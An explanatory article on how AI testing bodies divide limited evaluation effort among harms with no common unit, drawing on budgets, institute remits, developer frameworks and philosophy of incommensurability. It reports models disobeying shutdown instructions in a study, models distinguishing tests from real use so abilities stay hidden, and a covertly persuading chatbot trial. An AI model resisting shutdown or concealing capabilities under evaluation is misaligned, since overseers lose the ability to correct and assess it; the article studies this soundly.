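# Allocating limited AI evaluation effort across harms that cannot be measured on one scale

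## What a testing body must divide, and among which harms

Allocating AI evaluation effort means deciding how much testing each possible harm should get, when nobody can test for all of them properly. A testing body is an organisation, public or private, that examines AI systems for harmful abilities or behaviour. An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or does to the people who use it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in November 2023, is the largest government team in the field, according to its own *Our Research Agenda*. Its American counterpart was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gives the new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Private organisations such as Apollo Research also test models, often before release and by arrangement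 with the developer.

Testing bodies look for harms that have little in common. One test may measure how often face-matching software identifies the wrong person, and another how much a chatbot changes people's opinions. The results are in different units, so staff cannot add them up or use them alone to decide what to work on next month.

### What runs short

Specialists are scarce and hard to move between types of harm. AISI has more than 80 automated cyber evaluations, which it can run quickly on a new model, but its staff have found that such tests often miss the most a model can do when a skilled person uses it. So it also has teams of cyber and AI experts probe models directly. Someone who can judge whether a model has really broken into a server is unlikely to know how to run a persuasion experiment on several thousand volunteers. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are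 reporting* (2026) described the whole US organisation as "tiny".

Testing also uses up computing power quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes ten attempts by one model at a single exercise, each allowed up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes).

A testing body must also divide its days with the model before release. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the US company Anthropic, had one week. They argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses using tools they already have, but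 usually lack the time to design new tests or re-run the ones that failed. A testing body with more money can eventually get more specialists and computing time, but it can't buy more days because the developer sets the release date.

Access can also determine which tests a testing body can run. Because of Kimi K3's hosting arrangements, UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of their cyber tests on it, and they had to estimate its overall cyber ability from one set of 41 tasks, with a wider margin of error than for other models. Testers may also need to do more work now before they can trust a result. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability can stay hidden until after release.

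### Four harm areas, each with its own unit

Testing bodies sort harms into areas, and their lists differ. The AI Security Institute has six: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Discrimination is not a separate area on its list. Bengio and colleagues covered bias in the 2025 edition of their report but left it out of the 2026 edition, which they narrowed to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Other public bodies do test for bias.

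A discrimination test can compare error rates between groups of people. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the face-matching software behind the Police National Database (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). It ran searches for people who had no picture in a reference set of about 180,000 images, and counted how often the software returned a match anyway. At one match threshold (the setting for how alike two faces must be), the software did so in 0.04% of searches for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. For Black women the rate was 9.9%. A stricter threshold removed the false matches, but the software then missed more of the people who were in the set, and it missed Black subjects most often. The unit of measurement is therefore a gap between two percentages, and the operator's choice of threshold affects both the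 size of the gap and whether it is in false matches or missed ones.

Misinformation is harder to measure. One approach is to measure persuasion, since a false claim does most of its damage when people believe it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters moved agreement 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. The result bears on misinformation because shifts were larger when persuaders made more checkable claims, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. However, among people whom the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the AI effect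 had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer to everyday use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for ordinary tasks. With some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support by 1 percentage point. At the end of the study, a single openly persuasive conversation with a separate group moved support by 21 points.

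Both teams report results in points, but they define a point differently. For Hackenburg and colleagues, a point is one hundredth of an agreement scale, averaged over everyone. For Velez and colleagues, it is one person in a hundred changing sides in a hypothetical vote. Velez and colleagues also measured the open conversation on a five-point agreement scale, where it shifted answers by 0.49 points. Rescaled to run from 0 to 100, that shift is about 12 points, close to the 12.9 that Hackenburg's team found. Even results in the same harm area may need conversion before anyone compares them.

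For cyber misuse, evaluators can count attack steps. UK AISI and CAISI had Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, attack a simulated corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, there was no penalty for triggering alarms, and the builders had deliberately included an attack route.

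Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot reliably stop or correct. Nobody wants to stage the full event, so evaluators look for smaller signs of it, such as whether a model stops working when an authorised person tells it to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) told seven models to stop partway through three kinds of computing task. The models disobeyed 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of the time on the three kinds, and one model disobeyed 11.7% of the time in one setting. In an earlier run, where models could not check who had sent the instruction, the same model disobeyed 47.5% of the time in that setting. A disobedience rate therefore means little without a description of the set-up.

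### Score, harm, probability and the worth of a test

It is tempting to read any of these figures as the size of a danger. That runs together four quantities:

- the test score, which is what the evaluators measured
- the size of the harm, meaning how many people it would hurt, how badly and for how long, if it happened
- the probability that it happens, over some stated period
- the worth of running the test, which depends on what somebody would do differently after seeing the result.

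A false match by the face-matching software can hurt the person in the database whom the police then investigate, rather than the unknown person in the photograph, and how much depends on what the police do next. According to the UK government's *Summary* (2025) of the test, forces run around 25,000 searches a month, two people check any match before it counts, and investigators must look for other evidence before acting on it. An analyst cannot count the people wronged each month by multiplying 25,000 by 5.5%, which gives 1,375. The analyst would need information that the laboratory's percentages do not include: how many searches concern people who are missing from the database, whose faces the police search for, which threshold they use, and how many false matches the reviewers catch.

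Persuasion scores can differ greatly from what happens in ordinary use. The 21-point shift measures the effect of a persuasive conversation once it takes place. In the eight-week trial, 40% of the people with the covertly persuasive chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to prompt one. The margin of error around the 1-point shift includes zero, although a finer measure of attitudes did detect a small effect. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies. That seems right for a company that quietly steers its chatbot's ordinary users on a policy few of them ever discuss. The trial is much weaker evidence about a campaign that contacts voters and deliberately starts the conversation. One point could also matter in a close vote if the chatbot had enough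 users.

For cyber misuse, the part of the probability that the exercise doesn't measure depends mostly on people. Someone has to want to attack a network, gain a first foothold in it, which the model is given at the start of the exercise, and then get past defenders, who are absent from the simulation. The AI Security Institute's cyber work includes frameworks for relating test results to real-world risk, so estimating risk from a score is itself a research task.

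A test for a modest harm can be valuable if its results bear on decisions people have yet to make. After the face-matching results, the Home Office bought a new algorithm that can run at settings with no significant variation between demographic groups, the police reissued their guidance, and ministers asked for an inspection. A test for a far graver harm can be worth nothing if no possible result would change what the developer, the government or anyone else does. The resources a test requires also matter, and they vary greatly between evaluations.

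### Why a scale from 0 to 100 does not help

An obvious repair is to put every score on one scale. The arithmetic is simple:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − bottom) ÷ (top − bottom)

For Kimi K3, with the bottom of the scale at 0 steps and the top at 32, step 17 becomes a score of 53 out of 100. For the face-matching software, the gap in false matches between Black and White subjects is about 5.5 percentage points. If the top of its scale is the largest possible gap, 100 points, the software scores about 5.5, and cyber misuse looks about ten times as serious as discrimination. But nobody would buy software with a gap that large, so the staff might instead set the top at 10 points, the worst gap they expect to meet. The software would then score 55, and discrimination would rank as more serious than cyber misuse solely because the staff chose a different end-point.

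The choice of measure is as much of a problem, because accurate scores on the same 0-to-100 scale can differ widely. Kimi K3 scores 53 by average steps and 10 by finished attacks. On a separate set of 41 tasks, which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, it scores 0 by the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing.

The rescaled scores would be comparable only if their end-points were equally bad. Someone would have to judge, for example, that a gap of 10 percentage points in false matches is as bad as a model that completes all 32 steps. That judgement sets an exchange rate, the amount of one harm that someone considers as bad as a given amount of another, and no evaluation produces one. Even with the end-points fixed, the middle of the scale would need its own judgement, because the step that completes an attack may matter more than the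 sixteen before it. Philosophers call things incommensurable when they lack a common unit, and the test results in these four harm areas plainly lack one.

### An invented testing body with 100 evaluator-weeks

A small invented case makes it easier to see what a method for dividing the work would have to deliver. Imagine a testing body with 100 evaluator-weeks to spend, where an evaluator-week is one specialist's work for one week. It has four harm areas: discrimination (D), misinformation (M), cyber misuse (C) and loss of control (L). Its staff must choose four amounts, none of them negative, such that

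D + M + C + L = 100.

The case is simpler than real ones because any specialist can work in any area, and there is enough computing power and time with the model to use every evaluator-week. The staff have an earlier test result for each area, measured in that area's own unit, but no agreed way to convert between the units.

Even in whole weeks, there are 176,851 ways to make the split. Giving each area 25 weeks is still a choice, although it is the split most people would think of first and it avoids arguing about which harm is worse. If the staff move one week from discrimination to cyber misuse, discrimination gets 24 weeks and cyber misuse gets 26. To judge whether that is an improvement, they need some view of how bad each harm would be, how likely it is, and what action one more week of testing in each area would lead to.

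## How evaluation effort is divided today

The European Commission has published a split of this kind, measured in euros instead of evaluator-weeks. Its AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, and in 2025 it advertised for contractors to help test those models. The tender, "Technical Assistance for AI Safety", consists of six contracts, or lots. Five each cover one kind of risk, and the sixth pays for shared testing software.

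### The European Commission's tender

| Lot | Estimated value (million euros) | Share of the five risk lots |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 2.0 | 25% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 1.8 | 22.5% |
| Loss of control | 1.8 | 22.5% |
| Harmful manipulation | 1.2 | 15% |
| Sociotechnical risks | 1.2 | 15% |
| Shared testing interface | 1.08 | – |

The lot values come from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who helps organisations bid for EU contracts. The post links to the official notice, number 272332-2025. The six values add up to 9.08 million euros, the same total as in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a notice to bidders that shares its name with the law, lists the same six lots.

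The tender's estimated value later rose by 250,000 euros to 9.33 million, according to licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a Romanian listing from July 2025. The listing gives no breakdown by lot and no reason for the increase. If the Commission added all of it to loss of control, that lot would be worth 2.05 million euros and would overtake cyber offence as the largest. The increase could not bring either of the two smallest lots above 1.45 million, so both would still be smaller than the lots for the other three risks.

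Discrimination also shares the sociotechnical lot with other risks, which the forum post describes as including bias and threats to freedom of speech or to health. The hypothetical testing body could still copy the Commission's split by counting the whole sociotechnical lot as discrimination and the manipulation lot as misinformation. Leaving out weapons and the shared software, it would then give about 19 of its 100 evaluator-weeks to discrimination, 19 to misinformation, 32 to cyber misuse and 29 to loss of control.

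The split is fairly even, with the largest risk lot worth only two-thirds more than the smallest. One likely reason is that much of the work is the same for every risk. Each contractor has to run workshops that produce risk scenarios and thresholds, build private evaluation tools, adapt public ones, write a reporting template and brief the AI Office regularly. It also has to run complex tests on request, such as red-teaming (experts trying to make a model misbehave) and uplift studies (comparing what people achieve with and without a model's help). A contractor could hardly do all that for 200,000 euros, even for a risk the Commission thought minor. The Commission says only that the scope of the tasks varies by lot. So the figures are weak evidence of how bad it thinks each harm is, even if budgets can reveal an exchange rate between harms.

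The winners of three lots have described their awards. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI leads the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for three years, with SecureBio and SaferAI as partners. The consultancy Technopolis Group has the sociotechnical work until the end of 2028, with collaborators including the Dutch research organisation TNO and Algorithm Audit. *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the cyber work went to the consulting firm Capgemini, together with Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory.

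Capgemini (2026) announced its selection on 5 November, nine months after FAR.AI did. The risk with the largest nominal budget may therefore have been one of the later ones to get a contractor, and models changed a good deal in those nine months.

The EU also plans to spend money beyond the tender. In *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Commission promised a separate call for an EU evaluation capacity that covers cybersecurity and should be running in 2027. If that money arrives, cyber misuse will probably get a larger share of EU testing than the 25% in the table.

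The same few specialists work for several governments. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for red-teaming on the manipulation lot. SecureBio (2026) had already won a contract for biological evaluations from the American centre, CAISI. SaferAI has a contract of about £64,000 to review how the UK's AI Security Institute assesses risk, and the institute's parent ministry has published that contract (DSIT, 2025). Each government can formally set its own priorities, but for some harms they compete for the same specialists.

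### National institutes

The British government has changed its AI institute's priorities since setting it up. At the launch in November 2023, it promised tests for harms ranging from social ones, such as bias and misinformation, to the extreme case of humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

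That is why discrimination is missing from the institute's six areas. The government made a decision about remit and presented no comparison of how much harm bias and cyber-attacks do. The institute still studies persuasion because human influence is one of the six areas.

By 2025 the institute had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The EU tender, spread over three years, comes to about 3 million euros a year, so comparing the two bodies' percentages would hide a more than twentyfold difference in scale. The institute's total budget also doesn't show how it divides the money among the six areas. Outside contracts give a partial view. In July 2025 the institute's ministry concluded a contract for research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities, and Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* records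 18 bids for it. A contract notice doesn't show whether an institute bought in help because it thinks an area is important or because its own staff can't cover it.

In the United States, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute in the 2024 fiscal year. In June 2025, the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign AI systems for security flaws and malign influence. A month later, the White House's AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

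In practice, the centre continued to evaluate misinformation in one form, as a question about a foreign government's influence. When CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, it found that they repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it used for comparison. An analyst who looked only at the names of categories would have missed this work.

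India has made quite different choices. Its AI Safety Institute, announced in January 2025, works through a network of universities and other partners, under the "Safe and Trusted AI" part of a national AI programme. The first eight projects included work on bias mitigation, privacy, explainable AI and tools for auditing algorithms. The programme chose five more in 2025, including three for detecting deepfakes (fabricated audio, images or video) and one for measuring gender bias in language models used in agriculture. None of the thirteen was mainly about loss of control.

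Much of the Indian work builds tools, such as deepfake detectors, rather than evaluating models, so counting projects overstates how much testing India does. When the government approved the national programme in 2024, it set aside only 20.46 crore rupees (a crore is ten million) out of about 10,372 crore, or 0.2%, for Safe and Trusted AI. Bias makes up a larger share of India's safety projects than of the British institute's agenda, but India may still fund less bias testing because its safety budget is small.

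### The risks that developers track

Developers run most of the tests on a new model before release, and several have written rules about which dangers can delay or prevent that release. OpenAI's rules are in its Preparedness Framework. The first version, from December 2023, had four tracked categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI cut the list to three: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model speeding up AI research itself). It moved nuclear threats and some forms of autonomy to a second group for further research.

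To be tracked under the 2025 rules, a risk has to meet all of these conditions:

- there is a plausible way for it to happen
- evaluators can measure it
- it is severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
- it is new, compared with what people could do without the model
- the harm is immediate, or nobody can put it right afterwards.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address persuasion in other ways, such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating misuse.

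A risk that fails any one of these conditions is excluded, even if it meets all the others, so nobody has to decide how much discrimination is as bad as a cyber-attack. Discrimination would have trouble meeting them all, because it usually hurts people one at a time and a court or an employer can sometimes correct it. The conditions don't account for how much harm of this kind can add up over years.

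A developer may still test for a harm it does not track. OpenAI, for example, has continued to publish bias results with its new models. But a model that crosses a threshold in a tracked category needs safeguards that meet the framework's standard before release, while no such rule applies to a model with a bad bias score.

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes settings, where severe harm could reasonably be expected. The two companies had access to much the same research and disagreed mainly about what kind of harm belongs in such a framework, which persuasion experiments could not have settled. Meta's framework of February 2025 was narrower than either,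 covering only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

European rules now limit developers' freedom to choose which risks they assess. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. By signing it, OpenAI took on a duty to assess manipulation a few months after removing persuasion from its own framework. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying obligations since 2 August 2026.

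Sociotechnical risk is the only risk lot in the tender with no counterpart among those four. Signatories must also consider other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more room to conclude that a given model poses none. The 1.2 million euro Technopolis contract is therefore more important than its size suggests, because it will give the AI Office its own tests for the risk that developers can most easily leave out.

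How much a developer tests for each harm matters, as well as which harms it tests for. Two developers may both test for manipulation, one with a day of automated questions and the other with a trial on thousands of people. The Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes work by researchers from the centre (the European Commission's science service) and the AI Office on how evaluations can give meaningful information about risks without overburdening developers.

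### What audits of coverage count

A few research teams have tried to measure which harms get attention across the field. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined how 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources from outside evaluators covered seven kinds of social impact, including bias, unequal performance between groups, privacy and environmental costs. It also drew on interviews with developers. Developers' reporting was sparse and had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias and unequal performance more widely and in more depth than developers did.

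That result could be a reason for a public testing body to step in, if developers are neglecting discrimination, or to focus on other harms, if academics and non-profits are already doing the work. The audit doesn't show which is true, partly because it covers only what organisations publish. A developer may run a bias test without publishing the result, and interviewees said that such disclosures often get low priority unless customers or regulators want them. The audit is also limited to social impacts, so it can't be used to compare effort on discrimination with effort on cyber misuse or loss of control.

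*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi et al., 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks (standard question sets for comparing models) by the capabilities and tendencies that matter under the EU's AI rules. Most of the relevant questions concerned a few tendencies, above all making things up. No question tested for three abilities central to loss of control: evading human oversight, self-replication and developing AI without human help.

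The zero is largely a result of which benchmarks the team chose. Most of the six are general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and nobody designed them to test whether a model can copy itself to another computer. Evaluators usually study such abilities by giving a model a task and watching what it does, as Biyani and colleagues did when they told models to stop partway through a job. The sample didn't include tests like that. The audit still shows that a developer reporting good results on these six benchmarks would have shown nothing about those three abilities.

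A third audit mapped 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and safeguards. The cards averaged about seven evaluations each. Counting whole evaluations avoids giving a test more weight just because it has many questions. But it treats a quick automated check the same as a months-long study with human volunteers, and it misses any evaluation the developer left out of the card.

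The number of questions in a benchmark depends heavily on how people write them. BBQ, a widely used benchmark for social bias, has more than 58,000 questions, which its creators generated from 325 templates by swapping in different groups and wordings. This is a sensible way to test whether a model treats the groups differently, but the total overstates how much thought went into evaluating discrimination. A simulated network attack with 32 steps may take far longer to build and might count as a single item.

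Suppose a testing body pays for two evaluations. The first is a 20,000-euro automated bias test with 50,000 questions. The second is a 300,000-euro uplift study in which 200 people try to break into computers, half of them with a model's help.

| What an auditor counts | Bias | Cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions, with the uplift study as one item | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| Evaluations | 50% | 50% |
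| Euros | 6% | 94% |
| Published reports, if only the bias test comes out | 100% | 0% |

Every row accurately describes the same work, but an auditor would urge the testing body to do more on cyber misuse if they counted questions and more on bias if they counted euros.

Spending in euros is the closest measure of what a testing body has to divide, because it at least reflects what the body gave up to run each test. But spending depends on prices as well as the amount of work. Cyber specialists may cost more per week than survey researchers, and a study that needs few staff can still be expensive if it uses human volunteers or a lot of computing time. If a specialist week cost 10,000 euros in one area and 5,000 in another, equal budgets would buy twice as much work in the second. To compare the Commission's split in euros with one in evaluator-weeks, an analyst would need each contractor's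 staffing plan and daily rates.

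## What it means for harms to lack a common measure

An analyst who had every contractor's staffing plan would know only how much work goes into evaluating each harm. Deciding whether one harm should get more requires comparing the harms. People often object that this is impossible because discrimination and cyber-attacks have no common measure. They can mean different things by this, and in some of those senses the objection is true but does little to stop a testing body from dividing its budget.

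### Harms without a unit and harms without a ranking

Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, traces the idea of incommensurability to the Pythagoreans, who discovered that no ratio of whole numbers gives the length of a square's diagonal relative to its side. The diagonal is clearly longer, so two things can lack a common measure and still have an obvious order.

There are therefore three different claims that someone might make about a pair of harms:

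- The harms are incommensurable, so they have no common unit. Nobody can say that one wrongful arrest is as bad as, for example, 40 stolen medical records.
- The harms are incommensurable, but people can still rank them. A hospital losing its computers for a week is worse than one unfairly rejected job application, though nobody can say how many times worse.
- The harms are incomparable, so people cannot rank them either. Neither is worse than the other, and they are not equally bad.

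Philosophers don't all use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" in the same way. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher whose work in the 1980s shaped the current debate, used them interchangeably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" for things that nobody can rank. A philosopher who calls values incommensurable may therefore mean that nobody can rank them, which is a much stronger claim than that they lack a common unit.

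There are also cases in between. Chang describes comparisons that people can make only with a rough range of numbers. Staff might agree, for example, that a successful attack on a hospital is between 5 and 50 times as bad as a wrongful arrest. That range is far from a common unit, but it is much more useful than no comparison. Some pairs of harms also share a unit even though no unit covers all harms. For instance, an economist can count both ransom payments and fraud losses in euros.

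People who say that equal treatment is beyond price, meaning that no amount of money could justify discrimination, are ranking equal treatment above money. Chang similarly argues that people who would refuse to sell a friendship have compared it with money, because they are putting friendship first.

She also argues that two things can be compared only in some particular respect. Two careers may be incomparable in how much they contribute to a good life, yet one may clearly offer more financial security. Staff therefore cannot answer whether discrimination is worse than cyber misuse until they specify in what respect. They might get a clear answer if they asked which causes more financial damage, but the difficulty returns when they ask which of two programmes would do more overall to protect the public.

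### The small-improvement argument

Raz proposed a test for incomparability that much of the later debate relies on, and Andersson and Herlitz quote it in *Value Incommensurability*. Two options are incomparable if neither is better than the other and one of them could improve without becoming better than the other. Raz's example was a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. The test suits a testing body because it applies to options, and a testing body chooses between programmes of work, never between harms in the abstract.

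Suppose the testing body can spend 25 evaluator-weeks on one of two programmes. The discrimination programme would check whether face-matching software and automated hiring tools make more errors with some groups of people than with others. The cyber programme would build a simulated company network with active defenders and measure how far new models get when they attack it. To the staff, neither programme seems better at protecting the public. Then someone finds a way to include one more hiring tool in the discrimination programme at no extra cost. The argument goes like this:

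1. The discrimination programme is not better than the cyber programme, and the cyber programme is not better than the discrimination programme.
2. The discrimination programme with the extra hiring tool is better than the original discrimination programme.
3. The discrimination programme with the extra hiring tool is still not better than the cyber programme.
4. Therefore the original two programmes were not equally good.

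If the two original programmes had been equally good, any improvement to one would have made it better than the other. Adding the extra hiring tool improved one programme but did not make it better than the other, so the two were not equally good. Since neither was better to begin with, they are incomparable.

Premise 2 is hard to dispute, because the improved programme contains everything in the original plus something useful. Premises 1 and 3 are weaker. The conclusion follows only if neither programme *is* better, but the staff know only that neither *seems* better. Similarly, someone holding a parcel in each hand may feel no difference between them, even after a friend slips a coin into one. This doesn't show that the parcels differ in some way other than weight.

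The argument also depends on the improvement being small. If the discrimination programme could check every hiring tool in the country with the same 25 weeks, the staff would probably choose it. So some discrimination and cyber programmes may be incomparable while many others are easy to rank.

### Ignorance, vagueness or a fourth relation

The simplest alternative explanation is that one programme is better, or the two are exactly equal, but the staff don't know enough to tell which. In a real testing body, this lack of knowledge must be a large part of the difficulty. The staff don't know how many people the hiring tools reject unfairly or how many attackers would use the models, and research could reduce both uncertainties.

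Suppose the staff learned that the discrimination programme would spare 300 people an unfair rejection and the cyber programme would prevent a two-day shutdown at one hospital. Many people would still be unable to say which was better, and changing 300 to 301 would not help them. Andersson and Herlitz think that more study doesn't settle cases of this kind, such as whether hearing is more important than speaking. Someone who thinks ignorance explains the difficulty can answer that people may also be ignorant of how much things matter. That answer is hard to refute, but it doesn't point to any information the staff could look up.

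In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book, the philosopher John Broome argues that the explanation is vagueness. Some people are borderline bald, and counting their hairs would not settle whether they are bald. "Better" can have borderline cases too. Broome treats a vague word as a set of precise meanings and counts a statement as definitely true only if it is true on all of them. On one precise meaning of "protects the public better", hours of disruption weigh heavily and the cyber programme is better, while on another, wrongs to individuals weigh more heavily and the discrimination programme is better. For each programme, then, the claim that it is better is neither definitely true nor definitely false. On this view, the staff would be wrong to assert premise 1, and the argument for incomparability would fail.

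Broome once thought he could show that vagueness rules out incomparability. His argument relied on what he called the collapsing principle: if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. The philosopher Luke Elson found a counterexample, which Broome now accepts. Elson prefers to take holidays in large countries and otherwise doesn't care about their size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely is not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it is not definite that France is not better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better, which requires France to be definitely large. Comparing France with China in the same way implies that France is definitely not large, which is a contradiction.

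Broome still has other arguments, including one about gradual change. If the staff add attack exercises to the cyber programme one at a time, it seems to get steadily closer to being better than the discrimination programme. Vagueness explains this easily, because with more exercises, more of the precise meanings of "better" favour the cyber programme. If the two programmes were truly incomparable over some range, it is less clear what would be changing within that range. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive.

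Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, offers a different explanation. She argues that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides the three that philosophers have usually assumed are the only ways comparable things can be related: better, worse or equally good. On her view, the two programmes are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good.

Her chaining argument for this starts from a case where the two programmes are clearly comparable. Suppose the staff remove attack exercises from the cyber programme until everyone considers it worse than the discrimination programme. Chang holds that a small change in a single respect cannot make two comparable things incomparable. So the programmes must stay comparable as the staff put the exercises back one by one, until all of them are back. If neither original programme was better and they weren't equal,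 they must be comparable in some fourth way.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument resembles the puzzle of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. Reasoning by small steps is misleading when a word is vague, and Elson argues that "comparable" is vague. The objection is serious because the argument needs every step in a long series to be correct.

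A testing body needs a standard for what counts as a reasonable choice, even if philosophers haven't settled this question. The usual standard requires an option to be at least as good as every alternative, so neither programme meets it if the two are incomparable. The economist Amartya Sen proposed a less demanding standard, which permits any option that is not worse than any other available option. By that standard, the staff may choose the cyber programme or the improved discrimination programme, but not the original discrimination programme while the improved one is available. Chang thinks Sen's standard is too weak for options that are truly incomparable, although she accepts that people can justify choosing either of two options that are on a par.

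### Does every budget set an exchange rate?

In *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* (1994), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein is less concerned with ranking than with how people treat what they value. He argues that people value things in ways that do not reduce to one larger value, and that they do not assess goods along a single metric. In one of his examples, a person who cancels lunch with a friend and feels bad about it could not properly offer the friend $20 as compensation.

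Different harms from AI can call for different remedies. Someone investigated by the police because of a false match may deserve an apology, a corrected record and a change in procedure. A company that loses money in a cyber-attack may mainly want the money back. If staff convert both harms into points on one scale, they will get a convenient total, but it won't show this difference.

*Comparison Excluding Commitments* (2016) distinguishes between having no suitable metric and publicly committing not to use one. A legislature that bans racial discrimination even when it is profitable has arguably made such a commitment. An economist might still be able to calculate a price, but the legislature has decided not to treat it as a reason.

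Critics reply that public bodies trade such goods against each other all the time. A euro spent on cyber tests cannot be spent on discrimination tests, so every budget sets an exchange rate, whether or not its writers admit it. Craswell, in *Incommensurability, welfare economics, and the law*, also denies that incommensurability undermines economic justifications for legal decisions.

The critics are right that a body with a fixed budget can't avoid trade-offs, but it is much less clear that an outsider can infer the body's values from how it divides that budget. Suppose a testing body spends 2.0 million euros on cyber misuse and 1.2 million on discrimination, the same amounts that the European Commission's tender gives to cyber offence and sociotechnical risks. This split doesn't necessarily mean that the body considers cyber misuse 2.0 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67 times as important.

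To check this, let *v*<sub>C</sub> and *v*<sub>D</sub> be the value the body places on one unit of useful results about cyber misuse and about discrimination. Let *r*<sub>C</sub> and *r*<sub>D</sub> be the extra results that one more euro would bring in each area at the current level of spending. If the body has divided its money as well as possible, it cannot gain by moving a euro from one area to the other, so

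*v*<sub>C</sub> × *r*<sub>C</sub> = *v*<sub>D</sub> × *r*<sub>D</sub>

and therefore

*v*<sub>C</sub> ÷ *v*<sub>D</sub> = *r*<sub>D</sub> ÷ *r*<sub>C</sub>.

The relative value depends on what the last euro buys in each area, and the budget alone doesn't show that. Different assumptions about returns give very different answers for the same 2.0 and 1.2 million:

| How results grow with spending | Implied value of cyber results relative to discrimination results |
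|---|---|
| Each doubling of spending adds the same amount in both areas | 1.67 |
| Results grow with the square root of spending in both areas | 1.29 |
| Each doubling adds twice as much in cyber as in discrimination | 0.83 |
| The first million in each area pays only for setting up, and each doubling of the rest adds the same amount in both | 5.00 |

The body might therefore value cyber results five times as highly as discrimination results, or it might value them less. The figure of 1.67 is correct only under one assumption. Even then, it is an exchange rate between test results, such as finding one more software flaw and finding one more biased hiring tool. To convert it into an exchange rate between harms, an analyst would also have to know how much harm each result prevents.

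All four figures assume that the body divided its money as well as it could by its own standards. Real budgets also reflect bargaining, last year's figures and the least that a contractor needs to do the work at all, which was probably a factor in the Commission's tender. If that minimum made the body spend more on discrimination than it wanted to, the calculation gives only a lower limit for the relative value of cyber results. Or the staff may have thought several splits equally defensible and picked one, in which case the budget doesn't show that they thought the others worse.

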